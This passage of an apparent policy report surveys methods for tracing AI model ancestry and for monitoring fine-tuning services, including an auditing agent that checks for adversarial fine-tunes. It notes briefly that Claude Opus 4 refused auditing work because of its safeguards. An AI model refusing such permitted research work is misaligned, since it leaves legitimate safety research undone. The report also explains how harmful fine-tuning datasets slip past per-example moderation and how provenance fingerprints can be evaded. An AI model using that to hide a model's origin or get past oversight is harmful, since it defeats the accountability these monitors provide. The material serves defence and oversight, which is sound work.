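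On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80% to 90% of the real relationships, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real. Li and colleagues later ran the test on 176 models of their own. It found 146 of the 160 derivatives and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

These results depend heavily on the format of the prompts. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reports that the same test had an AUROC of 0.988 across all the possible parents when every model received bare text. When the base models received bare text and the chat-oriented suspects received their usual chat format, as an investigator might have to do with a commercial service, the AUROC for base models as possible parents was 0.461, no better than guessing.

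Stemma uses multiple-choice questions so that answers can be compared whatever the wording around them. From 3,000 questions, it selects 40 that the possible parent answers wrongly, with confidence and regardless of the order of the options, and on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use shared copying errors in much the same way to work out which manuscripts descend from which. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B matched its parent's choice on 39 of the 40 questions, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10.

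On 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, Stemma had an AUROC of 0.967 and found 86 of 98 related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. Its AUROC was 0.995 in another test, in which the researchers changed system prompts, added retrieval or altered the sampling settings. That test was probably easier because it left out merged, quantized and distilled models, as well as all fine-tuned models except the developers' own chat versions. A check takes 38 seconds once the questions are ready, but preparing them requires the possible parent's token probabilities. A developer can use Stemma to look for descendants of its own model, but an outsider cannot if the parent returns only text.

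All these tests compare a suspect model with particular candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes a method that returns a list of possible ancestors. The list is guaranteed, with a chosen probability such as 95%, to include every true ancestor among the candidates. It may also include models that are not ancestors, and it will miss any ancestor that wasn't a candidate.

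### Which model came first

Licence disputes and investigations of inherited faults depend on knowing which of two related models is the parent, because faults pass only from parent to child. Li and colleagues infer which is the parent using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

The method treats each model as a point in a space with one dimension for every weight. Fine-tuning a model on different data usually moves it in unrelated directions, so the lines from a parent to two of its children meet at roughly a right angle. The angle at either child is smaller, because the parent and the other child lie in roughly the same direction from it.

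In a two-dimensional example with the parent at (0, 0) and its children at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cosine of the angle between the children, measured from the parent, is 0. From the first child, the direction to the parent is (−1, 0) and the direction to its sibling is (−1, 1), so the cosine is 0.71. The method computes this cosine from each of the two models being compared and identifies the one with the lower value as the parent. Across the real models, the cosine averaged 0.023 from parents and 0.553 from children.

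The signal weakens when the child has changed much less than the witness. If λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's, and ρ is the cosine between the two changes, the method gives the right answer only when

ρ < λ/2

If a child moved a tenth as far as the witness, λ is 0.1, and a cosine of 0.05 between the two changes erases the difference.

With one witness, Witness Overlap identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions on 176 models from 16 families. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. Two simpler rules, one based on the overall size of the weights and the other on how often extreme values occur, reached 76.9% and 74.4%. A variant of the method that compares only the main directions of change identified the original model in all 16 families. Telling a parent and child from two siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%.

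The method assumes that another test has already identified the family, and all the models must have weights of the same shape. Li and colleagues checked its results against the models' declared parents, so some of its apparent errors may be errors in those declarations.

### From pairs to family trees

Neighbour joining, a standard algorithm from biology, builds a tree from the distances between many models by repeatedly joining the models or branches that fit together best. Ritch checked the results against 49 documented families, each made up of one model and all its known descendants. A family counted as recovered if a single branch separated exactly those models from the rest. Spanner's distances recovered 35 families and PhyloLM's recovered 20.

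Such trees have no root, so they show which models are related but not which came first. They also place every model at the tip of a branch, even one whose descendants are in the same tree. Someone who has the weights could use Witness Overlap to add the direction of descent.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers the ancestry of models available only through an API from the probabilities they assign to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and models later fine-tuned from it keep part of that increase. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on mathematics, and the result is then fine-tuned on translation. The final model should predict both kinds of example better than the original does, but only the translation examples better than its direct parent, the mathematics model.

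For each possible parent and child, their method, TRACE-Edge, calculates the change in fit to every task and then

score = largest gain − the greater of (second-largest gain, size of the largest loss)

If a candidate is the true parent, only one task has changed, say by 0.5, so the score is 0.5. If it is the grandparent, two tasks have changed, perhaps by 0.5 and 0.4, and the score is 0.1. If the two models are in the wrong order, the changes are losses and the score is negative. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

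The researchers tested this on 25 trees they built, each with seven or nine models. TRACE-Edge identified the correct parent for 74.0% of the models when it had the actual training examples, and for 55.8% when it had only similar ones. Treating every model as a direct child of the original would score 31.7%. These results are fairly good for so little access, but the method assumes that the investigator knows the original model and all the training tasks, and that no member of the family is missing. None of these assumptions is likely to hold for a commercial service whose provider doesn't disclose the model's history.

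### Merged models

A merged model has two or more parents, so it doesn't fit on a tree. TRACE-Edge excludes merges. Witness Overlap usually detects that a merge within one family descends from the original model, but it doesn't identify which models were merged.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) works out what went into some merged models. The tool reads small samples of the weights, using a fixed rule to pick the same positions in every model of the same shape. If someone averaged two parents in the ratio 60 to 40, each sampled weight is also a 60 to 40 average, so an ordinary regression can estimate the proportions. The parents are usually almost identical, which would make the estimate unstable, so the tool works with their differences from a shared base model and requires the proportions to add up to one.

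The published recipe for one merge, Monarch-7B, gives its three parents weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but labelled the case ambiguous because the merging method had added random changes and two of the parents were very similar. The tool also needs a list of candidates that includes the true parents. When the researchers tested another model using a list that had more distant ancestors but not the real parent, the tool gave one grandparent a weight of 0.44, which didn't correspond to any recipe.

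### The cost of a census

Spanner computes each model's fingerprint once, after which comparing two models takes milliseconds. Ritch estimates from timed runs on a processor that rents for $1.80 an hour that fingerprinting 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters each would take 16.7 hours and cost $30. Hugging Face listed 441,895 text-generation models on 23 November 2026. Fingerprinting them all would cost about $13,000 (441.895 × $30) if each had 8 billion parameters, or about $3,500 if each had 1.7 billion.

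These figures exclude download time. At 16 gigabytes each, the models would total about 7 petabytes, which would take 82 days to download at one gigabyte per second. modelDNA reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical model with 7 billion parameters, so downloading its samples at the same speed would take 12 to 37 hours. But its fingerprints hold less information than Spanner's, and most of its measures work only on models of the same shape.

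The $13,000 estimate is also based on the assumption that cost rises in proportion to the number of models, which is true of fingerprinting models but not of comparing them. Comparing all of the roughly 98 billion possible pairs among 441,895 models, at one millisecond per pair, would add about $49,000. Comparing each model with only, say, 1,000 likely ancestors would cost around $220.

False positives would be a bigger problem than cost. At a false positive rate of 1%, each model would be wrongly matched to about ten of those 1,000 ancestors, and the census would contain over four million false links. The census would need a much stricter threshold, but Ritch's test, with 6,432 unrelated pairs, is too small to measure the lower error rates this would require. A second method could check the matches if it doesn't make the same errors.

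Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error such a tool can make, so modelDNA returns no verdict when the evidence is weak. It made no false matches in 107 difficult comparisons, but the true rate could still be nearly 3%. They also learned from a dispute in 2025 to print the scores of unrelated models beside every result. An anonymous group had reported a correlation of 0.927 between the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen, and people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

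Keeping the census up to date would cost around $10 a day. This assumes that text models make up the same share of new uploads as of the whole hub, which means about 340 arrive each day. The set of shared tokens might shrink as models with new tokenizers arrive, but Spanner's AUROC fell by less than 0.003 when Ritch used only 64 tokens. Even a complete census of the hub would miss private and hosted models.

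### Heavy retraining and pruning

Enough further training removes the traces that weight-based methods rely on. Ritch compared two runs of Pythia-410M, a research model with published checkpoints, that began from the same weights and used nearly the same data. The distance between them was 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end, which is almost the value for unrelated models. Nikolić and colleagues argue that few modifiers will train a model that much, since it costs nearly as much as training from scratch. That is a fair point about hobbyists, but companies do retrain models heavily, and the nine models with continued pre-training had already reached a median distance of 1.441.

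Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, has a similar effect. Three models whose internal width had been pruned were at a median distance of 1.056 from their sources. Of the 83 pairs, Spanner missed only Llama-3.1-8B and its pruned and distilled descendant, Llama-3.2-1B. PhyloLM did better on pruning combined with distillation, but on width pruning alone it gave a distance of 2.843, well above its usual value for unrelated models. Using both methods covers more cases than using either one, but both might miss a model that had gone through several such changes.

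Most of these results also come from small models. *Training Leaves Traces* used language models with about 30 million parameters. Nikolić and colleagues tested models with up to 4 billion, and Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion. Ritch expects that larger models may require changes to Spanner. Many of the largest open-weight models divide their layers into "experts" and use a router to choose among them for each token. Spanner includes the experts' weights but not the router.

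### Publishers who hide or invent a parent

Accidental damage to the evidence is easier to deal with than deliberate concealment. Ritch did not test Spanner against a publisher who wants to hide a model's origin. Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that the suspect model's provider has not adapted it to their tests. Bin Adil and Aamir note that other researchers have already defeated fingerprints that seemed robust. For this reason, modelDNA combines several kinds of evidence and treats a mismatch between them as suspicious. High accuracy on ordinary public models therefore doesn't carry over to models from the few publishers with a strong motive to conceal a parent.

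Someone can also falsely claim credit for another person's successful model by presenting a close relative, such as its grandparent, as its parent. A test of relatedness would support the claim because the two models are related. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a trusted authority both models' weights, the weights from which the claimed parent's own training began, and a set of test inputs. The authority then checks whether the changes in the weights fit the changes in behaviour. This could help settle disputes, including in court, but an authority could hardly collect that much evidence for hundreds of thousands of models.

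### Close relatives that behave differently

A model's ancestry is a poor guide to how safely it behaves. When Ritch fine-tuned a model for 100 steps, its distance from its parent was 0.0176, slightly less than the 8-bit copy's 0.020. A model briefly fine-tuned on harmful data could therefore be closer to the original than a harmless compressed copy is. The random changes that Nikkumbh and colleagues tried support the same conclusion. Ritch lists as an open question how far a model can move from its parent before its safeguards stop working, and there may be no single answer. A variant made with a system prompt has the same weights as its parent, so its distance is zero whatever the prompt contains.

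Distances between models' answers are somewhat more informative. Yax and colleagues used them to predict scores on six standard tests of ability, and accounted for about half of the variation in scores between models. They did not try to predict refusals or other safety behaviour. If someone finds a fault in a popular base model, a family tree can identify the descendants that may have inherited it, but each one still needs testing.

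## Monitoring services that fine-tune models for customers

A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers knows each variant's ancestry because it has the parent model, the training file and the result. It can also test the variant before the customer uses it. In an early policy brief, Stanford HAI listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as offering or planning such services, and warned that customization conflicts with the safeguards in the original models. According to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), Google still fine-tunes Gemini for customers through Vertex AI, and Amazon offers the same for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. OpenAI, Microsoft and Thinking Machines differ in how closely they check fine-tuning jobs and in whether the variant stays on their servers afterwards.

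### One job from upload to release

A customer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* (2026), includes the log of a job to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI's system validated the files within seven seconds of the job's creation, started the job three seconds later, and saved a copy of the trained model after about 47 minutes. The safety test then hit an internal error on three retries, and the job failed.

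The provider first decides which customers to accept. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) requires Tinker customers to give accurate account details. Each customer must also declare that it is not on a US or similar sanctions list and that no listed party owns half or more of it. The provider gets all this information from the customer. OpenAI now accepts new fine-tuning jobs only from organisations that have already used its fine-tuned models, but it introduced this limit while closing the service, not to check customers' intentions.

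Next the provider can screen the dataset. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how the company's service did this in 2025. A program searched the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job failed if anything exceeded severity thresholds that customers could not change. Microsoft told the customer which categories had failed and did not charge for the job.

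Such screens also stop legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a job that failed with a count of 70 for violence. Her organisation was building a classifier and needed the flagged examples. It had permission to adjust the content filters on finished models, but the training screen was separate. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer ran a dataset through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which passed nearly all of it. OpenAI's fine-tuning service still rejected the file as unsafe, and the customer could not tell what threshold it had applied.

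Thinking Machines reserves the right to review customers' data, automatically or manually, but does not commit to doing so. Its standard terms also forbid uploading health information, so a clinic would need a separate agreement to fine-tune a model on patients' records there.

The records a provider keeps during training can document a model's lineage better than most public model pages do. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer must specify the base model, training file and method for each job. The base model can itself be a fine-tuned model, in which case OpenAI has the records of both steps. OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each pass through the data and keeps the last three. SiliconANGLE reported that Tinker can also save copies periodically during a run. An investigator could test these copies to find out when a variant's behaviour changed.

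After training, OpenAI tests the variant in 13 categories, including hate, threats, self-harm, sexual content, violence, propaganda and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the variant and tells the customer which categories it failed. In the 2025 version of its service, Microsoft simulated conversations with the variant and blocked it if harmful content in the four categories exceeded an acceptable rate.

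Neither list includes deception or sycophancy, two of the behaviours Domingues and colleagues measured after fine-tuning. A variant could therefore pass and still have changed in ways that matter to its users. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations, but it scheduled its evaluation tools to close on 30 November 2026.

The automatic tests can also change without the customer knowing. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an old job with the same data and settings, but the new variant failed OpenAI's test, which the first had passed. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. The case shows that a provider needs to record which version of a test each variant passed, though one case does not give an error rate.

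| Stage | OpenAI | Microsoft | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Existing, recently active customers only | For GPT-4o, current customers only | Customer declares its details and sanctions status |
| Dataset | Rejects files that its screen considers unsafe | Rejects files above a fixed severity in four categories | May review or remove data |
| Finished variant | Tests 13 categories and can block | Tests four categories and can block | Evaluations are for the customer's information |
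| Release | Through OpenAI's servers | Through Microsoft's cloud | Through its servers, or as a download for many open-weight models |
| Use | Requests still cross its servers | Requests still cross its servers, with content filters | May monitor and suspend hosted use |

The developer of the original model may also learn who its customers are, even when another company runs the service. Microsoft serves some models on behalf of other companies, and for some of these it may give the publisher a customer's contact details and volume of use.

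### When every example looks harmless

A screen that checks one example at a time can pass a dataset that makes a model harmful, because what a model learns depends on the combination of examples. Testing the finished variant can also miss the harm if it appears only under certain prompts.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) collected eight harmful fine-tunes from earlier research, choosing ones that could pass existing defences. They ran the training data through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of the datasets. In one of the others, it flagged only ordinary examples, including a passage about the fear of death. The ordinary examples in that dataset came from a public collection, of which the tool flagged 10.75%. A stricter threshold would therefore have stopped more harmless jobs without necessarily stopping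 this harmful one.

### An agent that audits the whole job

Egler and colleagues proposed giving all the evidence to an auditing agent, a language model that investigates a job step by step with a set of tools. They used Claude Sonnet 4 with no special training. They ruled out the more capable Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the work.

The agent can read individual training examples or request a summary of the whole dataset, which another model produces by processing 100 examples at a time. It can ask the original model and the variant the same question and compare their answers. It can also write and run short programs, or run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either in its standard form or adapted to patterns in the training data. When the agent has enough evidence, it writes a report and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses the score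 at which it will treat a job as harmful.

The test set also included five harmless fine-tunes, chosen to be difficult. Their training data included texts in Kashmiri, questions about proteins and disease, insecure code written for teaching, and the Alpaca dataset. All 13 variants came from OpenAI models. The researchers audited each variant 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 260 audits per set and more than 1,400 overall.

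| What the agent could use | Harmful audits detected, no false positives | Harmful audits detected, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus the adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits plus a final one, with data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% |

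Reading the data mainly helped the agent decide what to ask. In several cases it noticed an odd pattern in the examples, wrote harmful requests that followed the pattern, and found that the variant answered them while the original model refused. When it could use all the tools, it detected each of the eight harmful fine-tunes at least some of the time. It did worst on one whose training data contained no visible hint of the harm.

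The 56.2% detection rate represents 90 of the 160 audits of harmful variants. The corresponding 1% false positive rate represents one wrong flag in only 100 audits of harmless variants. Avoiding that flag would require a higher threshold, which would reduce detection to 6.2%. Even if the 100 audits were independent, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 5%. They were not really independent, because they covered the same five variants 20 times each. A provider's customers also train on far more varied data.

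Running ten audits followed by a final one may be the sounder choice. For the final audit, a second agent reads the ten reports, investigates further and gives the only score used. This method detected 49.4% of the harmful cases with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

Some of the high scores for harmless variants had a real basis. The Kashmiri variant sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent, and Qi and colleagues had found that the Alpaca dataset weakens refusals. But the agent also gave the protein variant high scores because it considered the variant's answers false medical information. Egler and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model too. A provider would have to decide whether it is looking for bad intentions or weakened safeguards,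 because a customer whose data has weakened refusals by accident should be helped to repair the variant rather than accused.

The results also depend on which model does the audit. When the auditor could see the training data and question both the original and fine-tuned models, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% at the 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Auditors built on newer models may do better, but people who want to evade an audit can also adapt. Egler and colleagues expect some to succeed, although their own attempts to distract the agent failed.

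### Why most flags would be wrong

Harmful jobs are probably rare among the jobs a provider runs, which makes any given flag much less likely to be correct. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 jobs are harmful. At a detection rate of 56.2%, the agent catches about 56 of them and misses 44. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless jobs, or 999. Only 56 of the 1,055 flags are correct, or about one in 19.

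If p is the share of jobs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

In the example, the share of flags that are correct is 0.000562 / (0.000562 + 0.00999), or 5.3%, which is about one in 19. With only a reading of the data, which has a detection rate of 23.1%, one flag in 44 would be correct. With only the standard benchmark, about one in 52 would be.

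The result is very sensitive to p. If 1,000 of 100,000 jobs were harmful, 36% of the flags would be right, but if only 10 were harmful, about one flag in 179 would be. No provider named here has published its own figure. The total of 100,000 is realistic, since OpenAI once reported that customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service.

The false positive rate matters just as much. In the first example, the rate would have to fall to about 0.056%, or one harmless job in 1,800, for half the flags to be right. Researchers would need more than 5,000 independent audits of harmless jobs with no wrong flags to show with reasonable confidence that an agent achieves this, and Egler and colleagues had 100 audits of harmless jobs, from five variants.

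The calculation also assumes that the 56.2% applies to whatever harmful jobs a provider receives. The eight test cases were selected because simple screens miss them, so the agent might catch a larger share of crude attempts, but it might catch a smaller share of jobs from people who know how it works.

### What human review would cost

A flag that is right one time in 19 does not justify blocking a customer automatically, but it could justify having a person review the job. Reviewing a flag would take less time than reading the whole dataset, because the agent's report contains the suspicious examples and the answers it obtained. If each review took an hour of a specialist's time at $100, the 1,055 flags would take one person about seven months and cost about $105,500, or roughly $1,900 per harmful job found. If each review took a full working day, the total cost would be about $844,000.

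Running the agent also costs money. Egler and colleagues estimate that an audit in which the agent sees the training data and questions both models costs about $1 and takes several minutes. This version has a detection rate of 20.3%. Giving the agent all the tools costs more, and running ten audits followed by a final one must cost over $10 per job. With the $1 audit, though, checking 100,000 jobs and spending an hour reviewing each flag would add about $2 per job.

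A $2 audit would add less than 2% to the cost of the experiment's fine-tunes, which averaged $120 through OpenAI's service, but almost 50% to the cost of the small Qwen3-8B run, which is $4.40 on Tinker. A provider of very cheap training could audit only some jobs, such as those that use its most capable models, or run the full audit only on jobs that a simpler check flags. With the second option, the provider would miss any harmful job that the simpler check missed. If that check were the data-only version, 77 of the 100 harmful jobs would never reach the full audit.

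Repeating the audit on flagged jobs is cheaper than human review, but it helps only if the two audits make different mistakes. A variant that no longer refuses some requests the original model refused will probably be flagged both times.

Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than money. Microsoft evaluates variants in workspaces reserved for each customer. It does not store training data in connection with the evaluation, and it logs only whether the variant may be deployed. This protects a hospital's or a bank's records, but a reviewer needs to see the examples that caused a flag, and anyone investigating an incident a year later needs more than a record of whether the variant was approved. A provider could keep a hash of the training file, the version of the test, and the auditor's report with personal details removed. An investigator could then confirm that a file the customer produces is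 the one used to train the variant.

A provider that keeps the weights can let a customer use a doubtful variant while it is under review, monitor that use, and switch the variant off if the review finds a problem. A mistaken release is therefore less serious than it would be for a provider that hands over the weights.

### When the customer takes the weights home

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places hosted fine-tuning between ordinary API access and open weights, because customers can change the model while the provider keeps control of it. The lab can lose that control on Tinker, its own fine-tuning service, because the terms allow customers to download many of the open-weight models they modify.

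In July 2026 the company also released its own model, Inkling. Customers can fine-tune it on Tinker, and anyone can download the full weights from Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to downloaded and modified copies as well as hosted ones. It forbids disabling the model's safeguards and makes anyone who offers a product built on the model responsible for compliance by that product's users. It also requires deployers to tell users about the system's known material limitations, and gives an address for reporting incidents.

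Thinking Machines could not test the variants that others would make, so it made some of its own before the release. It fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested these variants on tasks related to weapons and cyberattacks. The company reported that they were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. This is a useful test of a model's worst case, but it has to be done before the release, and it is little help in predicting what any particular customer's variant will do.

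### OpenAI closes its service to customers

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning, in which customers start training jobs themselves, to organisations that had never used it. From 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

Existing variants will work until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027, so a variant trained from one of them at the last moment will be usable for about a week. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

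OpenAI's email to developers, quoted by Sawers, gave its reasons for winding down fine-tuning. It said that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompt-based approaches are "now cheaper and faster". The company added that it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. This explanation concerns demand and cost, not safety. One customer, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suggested that OpenAI wanted to save money. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, guessed that it was short of processors.

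OpenAI's explanation is plausible for customers with modest traffic, but the calculation can differ for heavy users. Microsoft reports growing demand for fine-tuning from companies that run agents, and says that Docusign, which manages electronic documents, cut its cost per document by more than half with fine-tuned models. Microsoft sells fine-tuning, so it has an interest in promoting such examples. The two accounts could both be true if, as Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools, says, a few specialised firms train more than ever while most developers now work on the prompts and tools around the model.

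### Where the customers may go

OpenAI recommends switching to a newer model with better instructions, which is the simplest option. Customers who do this stay on OpenAI's servers, but their variants now consist of prompts, which OpenAI has to monitor differently.

Some customers can move to another host. Microsoft was still expanding its service in April 2026, when it announced that customers could train OpenAI's o4-mini from more than 13 of its cloud regions, at lower prices (Microsoft, 2026). It has also added open-weight models, including Qwen3 32B and Ministral 3B, to its hosted fine-tuning. If a customer trains and runs a variant of an open-weight model on a company's cloud service, that company can still screen the training data and monitor how the variant is used.

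Monitoring fine-tuning services misses variants that customers train on their own hardware or on rented bare processors, and loses track of those they export from a service like Tinker. A customer leaving OpenAI can't take its old variant along, but it usually still has the training file and can use it to train an open-weight model. Because the new variant has a different parent model and may respond differently to the same data, the customer can learn little about it from OpenAI's earlier safety test.

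No one has yet counted how many customers have taken each route. Most companies that left OpenAI's service probably wanted a convenient product and will choose prompts or another host, since running their own servers takes more work. Those with heavy traffic or very sensitive data have the strongest reasons to run an open-weight model themselves. People who want a model without safeguards needed OpenAI's service less, because they could already download thousands of such models. The closure removes one way for them to customize a strong hosted model, but it also removes one of the few places where a provider might have noticed what they were doing.

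Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Thinking Machines could show how large the shift is by publishing the number of new fine-tuning customers before and after May 2026. Thinking Machines could also publish the share of variants that its customers export, which would show how often a provider can no longer monitor a variant after training it. Neither figure would include people who train models at home.

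## Monitoring variants made with prompts and applications

A customer who replaces a fine-tuned model with a long system prompt still has a variant, but the provider no longer has a training job to screen or a finished model to test. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) describes how the builder of a custom GPT supplies standing instructions, files for the chatbot to consult, and "actions" that let it call outside services. None of these changes the model's weights, so comparing hashes or weights cannot distinguish a girlfriend chatbot from a tax assistant built on the same model.

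An application that makes a variant with a system prompt sends that prompt to the provider with every request, along with the user's message, any retrieved passages and the results of any tools. The provider also has the answer, the account that pays for it, and the time and volume of use. It could keep a register of variants by hashing each system prompt and grouping the requests that share one. Providers that charge less for cached input already have to recognise requests that begin with the same text. But a prompt that includes the date or the user's name gets a new hash every day or for every user, so the provider would have to separate the fixed part from the part that the application fills in.

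An API provider sees little of the product built around its model. A website may describe its chatbot as a licensed therapist in text that never reaches the provider's servers, or a program may act on the model's answers without anyone reading them. OpenAI sees more of a custom GPT because it also hosts the name, the description, the files and the page where people use it. Outsiders see even less than an API provider. In *GPTracker*, Shen, Shen and colleagues found that the GPT Store's data has a field for the system prompt, but it is empty for everyone except the builder.

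### What blocks a provider's view

Providers commonly keep requests and answers for a few weeks so that staff can investigate abuse. Some business customers, especially those with confidential records, negotiate zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store the request or the answer after sending the answer. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, and the provider may be able to keep the result. But staff cannot reread past conversations when someone reports harm, and they may miss abuse that is visible only across many requests.

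When a deployer uses a model through a cloud service, the cloud company, not the model's developer, holds the account and its records. The cloud company's contract with the developer determines what the developer learns, which may be only who the deployer is and how much it uses the model.

Other intermediaries build platforms on a model where the public can create characters. Graphika's *Character Flaws* examined communities that build harmful character chatbots. According to CyberScoop, Graphika found at least 10,000 chatbots advertised as sexualized minors, including some that called OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models through APIs. If a platform pays for the access, the model provider may see a single account with thousands of characters behind it. The provider can read the character instructions in each request and block harmful requests, but only the platform can identify who wrote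 the instructions.

A product can also send each request to whichever of several models is cheapest or best suited to it, so each provider sees only the requests sent to its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI could read the prompts but could not directly see the videos.

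| Arrangement | What the model's provider can see | Who may see more |
|---|---|---|
| Direct API access | The account, and full requests and answers for a limited time | The deployer |
| Zero-retention contract | The account and volume; content only during processing | The deployer, if it keeps logs |
| Cloud resale | Whatever the resale contract allows | The cloud company |
| Character platform or other intermediary | The intermediary's account and the requests it forwards | The intermediary |
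| Product that switches models | Its own share of the requests | The product's operator |
| Open-weight model on the deployer's own servers | Nothing | The deployer |

The last row includes many of the applications built on models with their safeguards removed.

### Grok in 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement, which called the change unauthorized. Users noticed because Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

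xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could read them and comment on changes. It also promised safeguards to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company did not say what had happened to the people involved. It had blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February too, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes.

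The published prompts soon proved useful, though they did not prevent the next incident. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Late on 7 July the company updated some of the code that feeds the bot. The next day Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, and xAI paused the bot's replies that evening. In its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI said that X's millions of users helped it identify problems quickly.

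xAI later blamed the code update, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said it had removed the outdated code responsible and reworked the system, and it published the new prompt. Anyone following the GitHub page could have seen the new instruction before the posts appeared, but the page would not have shown them an update elsewhere in the code. To find out how much each change contributed, someone would have to run the same model with and without each of them, and only xAI could do that. Outsiders also had no direct way to confirm that the published prompt was the one in use.

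In both months people noticed quickly because Grok posts in public. If someone made a similar change to a hospital's private assistant, each patient would see only their own odd answer and might not realise anything had changed. Deployers of private assistants need to keep their own log of prompt changes and repeat a fixed set of test questions after each one.

### Audits of custom chatbot stores

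Researchers have audited OpenAI's GPT Store several times and reported violation rates from under 1% to over half. The lowest rates come from searches for openly forbidden services. In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), a manual review of 1,000 GPTs found eight that violated OpenAI's policies, including one that offered gambling services.

Shen and colleagues ran a much larger search. They searched the store for 10,000 common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024 and collected 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored the GPTs' names, descriptions and suggested opening questions, and people reviewed the results. The researchers identified 2,051 misused GPTs from 1,634 builders. A builder who chose a bland description would have escaped this screening, so they also checked the web domains connected to the GPTs and found 50 malicious domains connected to 446 GPTs. Some of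 these GPTs posed as legitimate services such as trading platforms.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested behaviour instead. They searched for GPTs using terms such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework", sent five direct requests related to OpenAI's rules to each of 782 GPTs, and had a language model judge the answers. They counted a GPT as non-compliant if even one answer violated the rules, and 58.7% of the GPTs were non-compliant. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones.

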